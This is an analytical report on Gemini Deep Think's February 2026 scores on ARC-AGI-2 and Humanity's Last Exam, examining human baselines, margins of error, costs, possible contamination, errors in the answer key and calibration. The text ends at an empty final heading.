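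ARC Prize is a nonprofit that accepts money from AI companies, including some whose models it tests. Under its policy, sponsors have no access to hidden tasks and no say over what it publishes or when. Three outside academics review the testing methods, though not each result. These protections are reasonable, but with a single run of 120 tasks, a difference of a point or two between models could easily be due to chance.

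### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on 407 people in San Diego between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well participants did and their occupation or experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles. Participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and typically spent a little over two minutes on each.

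A task advanced only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. The leaderboard's "human panel" score of 100% comes from this rule and later checks on the chosen tasks. It means that at least two people solved each task, not that any one person solved them all. Participants attempted an average of 33 test grids each, far fewer than a full set contains.

Average human accuracy was much lower, and ARC Prize has published several figures for it:

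- 60% in the launch announcement.
- 62% of all attempts in the study, including attempts at tasks that ARC Prize later rejected.
- 66% of attempts at test grids in the tasks it kept. The data page gives the same figure for the public evaluation set.
- 75% for the tasks it kept, when the results are grouped by task.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, argues that even 60% is too high for the semi-private set. On average, about 4.8 people solved each task in that set, and ARC Prize said that nine or ten people had attempted each one, which gives about 53% at most. But the study's totals give only 7.3 attempts per test grid. If the semi-private tasks had the same number, 4.8 solvers would mean 66%, in line with the official figure. The true average is probably between 53% and 66%.

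The post makes a stronger point about the rule for keeping tasks. Suppose that only one person in nine can solve a certain task, and nine people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (8/9)<sup>9</sup> − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.26

so about a quarter of such tasks would pass. The test can therefore include tasks that most people fail, even though two people have solved every one. An AI system can score well above the human average by solving them.

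The study may also underestimate what people can do when they take their time. Participants received $5 per solved task in a session of fixed length, so they earned the most by skipping tasks that looked slow. They may also have settled on a plausible rule other than the intended one. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reconstructed the rules behind people's answers on ARC-AGI-1 and found that these rules were often simpler than the correct one. In one task, some people applied a single fixed transformation where the correct rule required choosing among eight.

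A model that scores above 60% has therefore beaten the average of a group of paid volunteers working quickly. This comparison is meaningful, but it is little guide to how the model compares with a capable person who has an afternoon to spend on the puzzles. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, thinks smart people can get 100 out of 100. The LessWrong post expresses doubt that anyone could get a perfect score on the semi-private set. The San Diego study didn't test people that way, so it can't settle the question.

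### Scores before February 2026

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, language models without a reasoning stage scored about zero. In May 2025, o3 at its medium setting scored 3.0%, compared with 53% on the first version of the test. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so the first reasoning models showed essentially no ability on the new test.

Scores rose quickly over the following months. The systems below were all tested on the semi-private set, except for NVARC.

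| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, no reasoning stage | 0.0% | $0.29 |
| NVARC, 2025 competition winner (private set) | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, before the upgrade | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 |

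The ARC Prize 2025 competition ran from March to November and attracted 1,455 teams. Their programs had to solve 240 hidden tasks in 12 hours, using about $50 worth of computing and no internet access, so entrants could not use the large commercial models. The winning team, NVARC, trained its model on many artificial puzzles, then trained it further on each task's examples during the test. It scored 24.03%, and the runner-up scored 16.53%. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which required 85%.

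Outside those limits, developers made progress by building systems around commercial models. Berman's program had Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, write 30 sets of plain English instructions for each task. Copies of the model tried the instructions on the example pairs, and the program then revised the best instructions, producing up to 40 sets for each task. It scored 29.4% at a time when the best language models scored about 16% on their own.

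The company Poetiq used a similar loop of proposing, checking and revising answers. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported that Poetiq at first announced its system had beaten the human average of 60%. When ARC Prize (2025) ran the version built on Gemini 3 Pro on the semi-private set, it scored 54%. This was the highest verified score at the time, but the lower figure shows why official scores depend on hidden tasks.

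ARC tasks suit this approach because a system can test proposed rules on the example pairs and discard any that give the wrong output. That makes it easier to choose among candidates, although a rule that fits all the examples can still be wrong.

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro also show roughly how much extra computation could improve results in late 2025. Poetiq's loop added 23 points to the model's own score at about 38 times the cost, while Deep Think added 14 points at about 95 times the cost. Both Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think solved one easy task from ARC-AGI-1, but Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000, according to Chollet and colleagues. The comparison with Poetiq is somewhat unfair to Google, because Poetiq had designed its system for this kind of puzzle and Google offered Deep Think for hard questions in general. Even so, it suggests that Deep Think was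 an inefficient way to solve ARC tasks before the February upgrade.

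## The 84.6% score: conditions, cost and meaning

The February version of Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 a task when ARC Prize tested it on the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. That is far above the average accuracy of the people who tried ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for ARC Prize, which was probably between 53% and 66%. On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, Deep Think scored 96.0% at $7.17 a task.

The costs are less certain than the scores. ARC Prize calculates costs from the prices ordinary customers pay, but in February only selected applicants could use Deep Think through the API. In a note on its leaderboard, ARC Prize says that some costs are provisional estimates based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices, and that it will test again once the model is released. The note doesn't name the model. Deep Think seems the most likely candidate, but the note could refer to the November 2025 preview. The preview's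 cost was also uncertain. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a post on LessWrong, gave it as unknown but "presumably" $44.26 per task on ARC-AGI-1.

If ARC Prize did apply Gemini 3 Pro's prices, the dollar figures effectively measure how many tokens Deep Think used. Google charged the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, so a Google system that cost ten times as much as another would have used roughly ten times as many tokens. This would be true even if Google later priced Deep Think quite differently.

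The whole run cost about $1,630, or $13.62 a task, compared with about $9,260 for the December version. ARC Prize's human volunteers cost less than either, earning roughly $7 for each test grid they attempted, including the session fee and the $5 bonus for a correct answer.

### The margin of error

A different set of 120 puzzles of the same difficulty would have given a slightly different score, and so would a second run on the same puzzles. The standard error is the typical size of these chance differences. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* tasks, it is

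√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.846 × 0.154 / 120) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. The true rate lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time, so Deep Think's could be anywhere from 78% to 91%. The formula treats each task as simply right or wrong, which makes it approximate for a score that includes partial credit. It also leaves out systematic problems, such as leaked tasks.

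The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A gap more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Compared with the February version | Score | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, its base model | 77.1% | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
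| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | 15.8 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | 31.7 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| December version of Deep Think | 45.1% | 39.5 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

Deep Think's lead over its rivals in February was therefore real. Its lead over its own base model is less certain, although this calculation overstates the uncertainty: both systems attempted the same tasks, so some of the chance variation in their scores cancels out.

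Deep Think's 7.5-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro corresponds to nine tasks. If Deep Think solved every task that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved and nine more, a difference that one-sided would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. If it solved 15 tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed but failed six that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The overall scores fit both cases. Deep Think probably helped, but we can't tell how much from these scores.

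### How much came from the base model

Google's four results on ARC-AGI-2 make it possible to separate the new base model from the extra computation, at least roughly.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| Deep Think, December version (with code execution) | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| Deep Think, February version | 84.6% | $13.62 |

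Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro added 46 points for 15 cents more per task. Running the new model in Deep Think mode then added 7.5 points at about 14 times the cost. By this calculation, the change of base model accounted for 86% of the 53.5-point improvement.

The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If Deep Think is added to Gemini 3 Pro before the base model is upgraded, the mode accounts for 14 points and the new base model for 39.5, or 74% of the total. This calculation assumes that the mode worked the same way in December and February, which is doubtful. In either order, most of the jump came from a better model rather than from more computation per question.

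Google presented 84.6% as the achievement of a special mode available to its highest-paying subscribers. A week later, anyone with access to Gemini 3.1 Pro could get most of that performance on these puzzles for less than a dollar per puzzle.

The mode had nevertheless become much more efficient since December, with its cost per task falling by more than four-fifths while its score nearly doubled. Google has not explained the lower cost. The mode may have run fewer or shorter lines of reasoning, or a stronger base model may have needed less exploration to find the rule. The December version had used so many tokens on one easy puzzle that there was clearly room for savings.

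Deep Think scored 14 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro in December and 7.5 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. The February gain was smaller, but it amounted to a third of the tasks the ordinary model got wrong, up from a fifth in December. The price of each additional solved task also fell, from about $545 to about $170. For someone with a problem that the ordinary model cannot solve, these figures are more useful than the rise in the overall score, though they can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of problem.

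On ARC-AGI-1, Deep Think's extra computation seems to have added nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 98.0%, two points more than Deep Think. That difference is too small to show that Deep Think lowered the score, and there was little room left for improvement. In November 2025, Deep Think had raised the score on the same test from 75% to 87.5%.

Base models also caught up with systems built by developers outside Google. Land built a solver for ARC-AGI-2 that generated candidate answers separately from text, images and code, then had a judge model compare the reasoning behind all of them in a single prompt. Unlike majority voting, the solver could pick a correct answer that only a minority of attempts had reached. It scored 72.9% on the semi-private set at $38.99 a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well on its own for a fortieth of the cost. Chollet and colleagues had predicted in January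 2026 that AI companies would eventually build general improvements of this kind into their own services.

### Does the score show general reasoning?

The Daily Pac's blog post *Is This AGI?* (2026), published after the release, takes the 84.6% as proof that Deep Think can learn new tasks and generalise instead of relying on memorised data. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

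There is a reasonable case that the score partly reflects an ability to work out unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize ran the test on unpublished tasks, each with its own rule, so the model could not have looked up the solutions. Large language models without a reasoning stage scored about zero despite being trained on enormous amounts of text, which suggests that general knowledge alone isn't enough. Brute force doesn't explain the improvement either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro cost hardly more to run than Gemini 3 Pro.

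The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* had already singled out ARC-AGI-2 as the clearest sign that the Gemini 3 models differed from their predecessors. The next-best model at the time, GPT-5.1, scored 17.6%, so Gemini 3 Pro nearly doubled the record and Deep Think more than doubled it. Even Chollet and colleagues, who are cautious about what their own test shows, wrote that AI reasoning systems had demonstrated "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle problems unlike what the model already knows.

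The simplest objection is that the hidden tasks may have leaked, since Google's servers had already received them at least for the tests of Gemini 3 Pro and the earlier Deep Think. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge the risk. The servers receive only the examples and the test input, not the correct output. To benefit much, Google would have had to keep the tasks, find the answers and train on them, all against the terms that ARC Prize now sets. There is no evidence that it did. ARC Prize can't rule it out by running Deep Think on the fully private set, because that would expose those tasks too.

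A stronger objection is that Deep Think was trained on similar puzzles, and there is some evidence for this. When ARC Prize tested the earlier Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompts contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and referred to 6 as magenta, matching the colours ARC uses for those digits. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data included enough ARC material for it to recognise the puzzles from their format alone. They could not tell whether Google had included the material on purpose.

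ARC Prize publishes its training tasks to teach the format, so recognising it isn't cheating and doesn't reveal the rule of an unseen puzzle. But the public and hidden tasks also use the same ideas, such as counting, filling and reflecting shapes. Most hidden puzzles may therefore be new combinations of familiar parts for a model that has practised on thousands of public or artificial ones.

Chollet and colleagues describe this as a new kind of overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises particular examples and then fails on the new ones in a hidden test set. A reasoning model can adapt what it has learned to similar tasks, so it can do well even on a hidden set if that set closely resembles its training material. The researchers think this was already happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they could not measure how much it raised the scores.

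Their evidence also predates the February upgrade. Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data presumably contained at least as much ARC material as its predecessor's, though Google has not confirmed this. One way to measure the effect would be to replace the digits in the puzzles with unfamiliar symbols. If recognition matters a great deal, the model's score should fall.

The size of the jump on ARC-AGI-2 is not good evidence of special training by itself. Between Gemini 3 Pro and the February version of Deep Think, the score rose by 53.5 points on ARC-AGI-2 but by only 10.9 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. A moderate improvement in reliability could raise an ARC score a lot, because an answer must be right in every cell and many of the puzzles require a series of steps. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 89% of the time would solve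 31% of such puzzles, and one that gets each step right 97.4% of the time would solve 77%. Real puzzles are not so uniform, but an improvement like this could produce nearly the whole jump from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Very small models give another reason for caution, because they can solve some ARC puzzles without general ability. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It guesses the output grid and improves the guess over up to 16 rounds, and it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and no training before the test, learns each puzzle from scratch by looking for the shortest description of the examples. It scored 20% and 4% on the same benchmarks. Neither system can hold a conversation or answer questions about anything else. Both scored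 far below Deep Think, so their results don't show that its method is narrow.

Cost matters because Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, not as the number of problems solved. ARC Prize plots scores against costs on its leaderboard for the same reason. By this standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% at $0.96 is arguably more impressive than Deep Think's 84.6% at $13.62. However, dollar cost is an imperfect measure because it covers the computation used during the test but not the cost of training the model. It also leaves out the years of visual experience a person brings to the same puzzle.

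ARC Prize says high scores show real progress but not general intelligence. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI can now reliably handle a type of task if the model's training data covers the subject well and there is some way to check an answer. ARC puzzles meet both conditions, since public examples are plentiful and a proposed rule can be tried on the example pairs. On this view, the same combination produced the gold-medal results in mathematics and programming in 2025. The researchers say human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way, but they probably overstate the difference, because people also reason better about things they know.

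Chollet argued in December 2024 that AI has not reached AGI as long as people can still devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. A score on one fixed set of puzzles, however high, cannot show that people have run out of such tasks, and ARC Prize was already preparing a successor to ARC-AGI-2 when Deep Think scored 84.6%.

The score is good evidence that Deep Think can work out and apply new combinations of rules in a puzzle format that was probably very familiar to it. It is much weaker evidence that Deep Think can solve problems in an unfamiliar format, or research problems without worked examples.

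### Why 84.6% did not win the prize

Deep Think scored 0.4 points below the 85% required for ARC Prize's grand prize, a gap of less than half a task out of 120, but even a perfect score would not have won the prize.

The prize depended on scores on the private set, but Deep Think was tested on the semi-private one. Competitors' programs also had to run offline on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, and ARC Prize ruled out services such as GPT and Claude. Winners had to publish their code and methods under licences that let others reuse them. Google would have had to release a working copy of Deep Think to qualify.

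The competition also limited computing power. The leaderboard gives its budget as $50 for 120 tasks, about 42 cents each, and entrants in 2025 effectively had half that because their programs ran on both hidden sets. Deep Think cost 30 to 65 times as much per task, and even its base model would have exceeded the budget.

In any case, no competition was open in February 2026. The 2025 competition had closed in November, and the next one did not open until 25 March 2026.

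The competition has these rules because it pays for methods that other researchers can study and run cheaply, whereas the leaderboard records what any system can do. In their January report, Chollet and colleagues had judged that the remaining accuracy gap was mostly an engineering problem, but that the efficiency gap still required new scientific ideas. Deep Think supported the first judgement within a month by almost reaching 85% at a high cost, and the 2026 competition tested the second.

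### ARC-AGI-2 after February 2026

The 2026 competition was the last to use ARC-AGI-2, so ARC Prize guaranteed awards to the top entries whatever they scored. Its rules, published in March, offered $425,000 for first place and another $200,000 to the first eligible system to reach 85%.

ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes the award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Faisal reports that the four teams shared $150,000, so the organisers seem to have changed the bonus after March.

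Chen's system was not clearly more accurate than the February version of Deep Think. The gap of 6.7 points is about 1.6 standard errors, and the two systems solved different sets of tasks. They differed far more in the conditions they ran under. Less than a year after Deep Think's February result, Chen's program solved these puzzles efficiently, running offline within the competition's limits, and anyone can now download it.

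This result makes leakage less necessary to explain Deep Think's score, because entrants reached the same level on tasks that ARC Prize had never sent to an AI company. But it also weakens the claim that such a score requires general reasoning. Four competition entries built specifically for ARC puzzles matched or beat Deep Think, which is a general research tool.

Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. That leaderboard uses the semi-private tasks, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% in November 2025. The best entries now score above 90% and only about ten tasks remain unsolved, so ARC-AGI-2 is of little use for comparing the strongest systems.

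ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and a list of permitted actions, and must discover by experiment how the game works and what counts as winning. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number needed by people playing for the first time. At launch, no verified model scored above 0.51%, and by July the record was only 7.78%, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the problem was ARC Prize's standard harness, the software connecting the model to the games, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest moves in long games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores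 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings like these if every API customer can use them and the tester reports them along with the cost, but rejected harnesses built specially for the benchmark. ARC Prize now tests some models both ways. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard harness and 99.9% for $19,000 with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that, with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, "none".

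| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, with the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | — |

The December scores come from Faisal, who gives no adapter result for Claude. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 for release in early 2027, with tasks meant to require new ideas, not just applying known ones.

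## The 48.4% score on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions with short answers. Most need graduate-level training or knowledge of a very narrow topic, whereas ARC-AGI-2 avoids specialist knowledge as far as possible. The February version of Deep Think answered 48.4% of the exam's questions correctly without tools, and 53.4% when it could search the web and run code. A substantial share of the exam's official answers are wrong, which makes both scores harder to interpret.

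### How the organisers built the exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, organised the exam. They described it in *Nature* in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

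A question had to pass several stages:

1. **Defeat the models.** The organisers tried each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if it had no image. A short-answer question had to defeat them all. On a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, since it might have guessed. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that passed.
2. **Pass expert review.** Reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates. Organisers and expert reviewers then chose the final questions and kept some private, to detect models tuned to the public ones.
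3. **Survive public checking.** After the release, the organisers paid people to report errors. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only when it could search the web, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) dates the final set of 2,500 to 3 April 2025.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, chemistry for 7% and engineering for 4%. The humanities and social sciences together make up half of the rest, and miscellaneous questions make up the other half. About 14% of the questions include an image. About 24% are multiple choice with at least five options, so guessing on those would earn no more than about 5% of the total marks.

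One public question is about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail, embedded in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. The model has to give the number of paired tendons that this bone supports. Hardly anyone outside bird anatomy would know, and reasoning alone is unlikely to help, though a model could guess a small number and be right. Other public questions include a Roman tombstone inscription to translate and a problem in advanced category theory.

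The model writes an explanation, a final answer and its confidence as a percentage. In the organisers' own tests, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini then compares the final answer with the official one. The organisers instruct it to allow small numerical differences and not to try solving the problem itself. A correct answer therefore gets full marks even if the reasoning behind it is bad, but gets none if the official answer is wrong.

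Scores were very low at first, partly because the organisers had removed most questions that models of the time could answer. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the organisers' paper, nevertheless called it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

### Results with and without tools

| Model | No tools | Search and code | Gain from tools (points) |
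|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Think, February version | 48.4% | 53.4% | 5.0 |
| Deep Think, December version | 41.0% | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% | 11.0 |

Without tools, the February version answered about 1,210 of the 2,500 questions correctly, 210 more than Claude Opus 4.6 and 185 more than the December version. With that many questions, the standard error of each score is only about one percentage point, a third of that on ARC-AGI-2. Deep Think's lead over Claude is about six times the standard error of the gap, so chance does not explain it.

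With tools, Deep Think led Claude by 0.3 points, or seven or eight questions. That is a tie.

Search tools let a model look up facts it never learned. For example, it may find the anatomy paper that reports how many tendons a hummingbird's tail bone supports. The organisers removed questions that were easy to look up, but they tested for this with the search models of early 2025, and newer ones can follow a much longer chain of sources. A model can also use code to do exact arithmetic or check thousands of cases, which matters because two-fifths of the questions are mathematical.

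Claude gained much more from tools than Deep Think did. Perhaps Deep Think could already solve many of the questions through extra reasoning, while other models needed code. Anthropic may also have given Claude a better search setup or more time to use it. The published scores don't show which explanation is right. For a scientist who can search the web, the scores with tools are probably the more useful comparison, and Deep Think had no meaningful advantage on them.

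It is also unclear how much the extra computation contributed. When the organisers grouped answers from six reasoning models by length, accuracy rose up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. This does not show that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because models tend to write most on the questions that are hardest for them. The UK's AI Security Institute varied the token budget directly and found that scores on this exam kept rising as the budget grew well beyond the usual limits.

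### How Google produced the numbers

Google computed Deep Think's scores itself and took those of Claude and GPT-5.2 from their developers. An outside test did not include Deep Think, but it broadly supports the scores Google lists for the other models without tools. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models five times each on the questions without images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 39.0% and GPT-5.2 33.4%, all within three points of the scores in Google's table.

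Google's blocklist for the runs with search included Hugging Face, where anyone can download the exam's questions and answers, but Google DeepMind names no other blocked site. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines this kind of leak in several search systems, including a Google research agent that runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers distinguish finding useful knowledge, which is legitimate, from finding the exact question with its answer. They conclude that the risk depends on how much the material a system can search overlaps with the test's sources.

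Blocking Hugging Face removes the most obvious source of leaked answers. But critics of the exam have also discussed disputed questions on GitHub and Reddit, and a list of corrections can help a model as much as the original answer key.

The scores without tools may also be contaminated, because the questions were public long before February 2026 and could have entered Gemini's training data. The organisers list models released after the exam separately for this reason. A score on their private questions would help show whether this happened, but Google's published results do not include one.

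### Errors in the answer key

The filter that made the exam hard also let mistakes through. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that solves it correctly appears to fail, so the question passes. About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts passed, or 19%. If only 3% of the attempts had a wrong official answer and all of those passed, they would make up about 16% of the questions that passed. Writers could revise a question and try again, so the real proportions will differ, but a low error rate among submissions could easily become a high one in the exam.

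Expert review was not strict enough to catch all of these. Phan and colleagues explain that reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

Before release, the organisers had students from leading American universities solve samples of questions in full, then discussed any apparent errors with the students and the question writers until they agreed. They did this twice, with 200 questions each time according to the *Nature* paper, though the paper's early version gives 300. After removing or revising questions with common faults, they estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the official answers in the public set.

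FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, reported a much higher error rate in July 2025. It used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions against published research, and found about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. These subjects make up 18% of the exam, so errors at that rate would affect about 130 questions, or 5% of the total. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

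In reply, the organisers commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. Counting a question as faulty if just one reviewer objected raised the rate to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. In several cases one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the official answer. The organisers also argued that some answers come from the question writers' own experiments and aren't in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option.

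The organisers make a convincing case for using several reviewers. Their point about unpublished experiments is weaker, because they also describe every answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If an outside expert cannot confirm an answer, a model's failure to give it is poor evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge.

Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked the whole exam. Experts judged each question, official answer and explanation separately, and several AI models tried each question eight times to help find suspicious ones. The researchers accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams then independently proposed corrections, and a final group of experts settled on 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were too uncertain to classify.

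Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a score, so they don't show that 46% of the marks were wrong. Correcting the faulty questions and answers raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 29.9 points on the affected questions and by 7.8 points on all text-only questions. Dividing 7.8 by 29.9 gives 26%, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 give the same result. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a fault in the problem or the answer that the researchers could fix.

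Some of the errors are clear, such as a medical question whose official answer put the damage behind a complete paralysis of one eye-movement nerve in the wrong part of the brainstem. Others are debatable. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which a quick draft model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. If the same model is used for both steps, the theoretical acceptance rate is exactly 1. The question writer answered "less than 1" because real chips produce tiny numerical differences between the two runs. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to 1, but an engineer could reasonably defend the original.

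Two studies from September 2026 examined physics questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) covers 99 text-only questions that require several steps of reasoning, and reports that 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded a larger set of 230 questions and found errors in 86. They blamed the automatic grader for only four mistakes, so wrong answer keys are a much bigger problem than bad marking.

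### The highest score an expert could get

Suppose a perfect expert gives the right answer to every question. If a share *e* of the questions is faulty, and the right answer still happens to match the official one on a share *m* of those, the expert's score is

1 − *e*(1 − *m*)

The table gives the result for *m* = 0, when a faulty question always costs the mark.

| Audit | Questions | Faulty or disputed | Highest possible score on such questions |
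|---|---|---|---|
| Exam organisers | Sample from all subjects | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Exam organisers, later review | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% | 82% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% | 71% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects, without images | About 26% | 74% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16% | 84% |
| *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* | 230 in physics | 37% | 63% |

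A model can still be marked right on a faulty question, for example when the most natural reading of an ambiguous problem gives the official answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20% on the faulty questions before Zhai and colleagues corrected them and 50% afterwards. If the 20% were all right answers, *m* would be about 0.4, and the highest possible score would rise from 74% to 84%, almost the same as the organisers' estimate. But Claude may have matched some official answers by making the same mistake, and the 689 uncertain questions probably contain further errors. A ceiling between 74% and 85% seems reasonable for the exam as a whole.

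On that estimate, Deep Think's 48.4% was between 57% and 65% of the marks a perfect expert could have earned. A score well above 85% would be a warning sign, because a model could hardly reach it without reproducing incorrect official answers.

Correcting the exam's faulty questions would probably not have reversed Deep Think's lead in the test without tools. The corrections raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 7.8 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 7.9. GPT-5.2 gained 10.0, which cut Gemini 3 Pro's lead over it from 7.1 points to 4.9. Differences of a couple of points between models can therefore depend on the faulty questions.

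### Calibration error

The exam also tests whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong. A well-calibrated model that claims 70% confidence on a group of questions gets about 70% of them right. To measure this, the organisers group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and combine the gaps:

calibration error = √(Σ *w* × (confidence − accuracy)<sup>2</sup>)

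*w* is the share of all answers that fall in the group. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on half the exam, where it gets 60% right, and 50% on the other half, where it gets 40% right. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, and the calibration error is √(½ × 900 + ½ × 100) ≈ 22 points.

Real models have done much worse than that. GPT-4o's error was 89 points, which means it was almost always both confident and wrong. GPT-5's was 50. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 56, compared with 45 for GPT-5.2 and 40 for Claude Opus 4.6, even though Gemini had the highest accuracy of the three.

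Faulty questions inflate these figures because a model can be confident and right but still be marked wrong. After the corrections, Gemini 3 Pro's error fell to 49 and Claude's to 32, so most of the overconfidence was real.

Google DeepMind lists no calibration error for Deep Think, and its methods document doesn't give one either. This is an unfortunate gap for a research tool, because a model that is right half the time is far more useful to a scientist if it can indicate which of its answers are likely to be right.

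### Scores in late 2026

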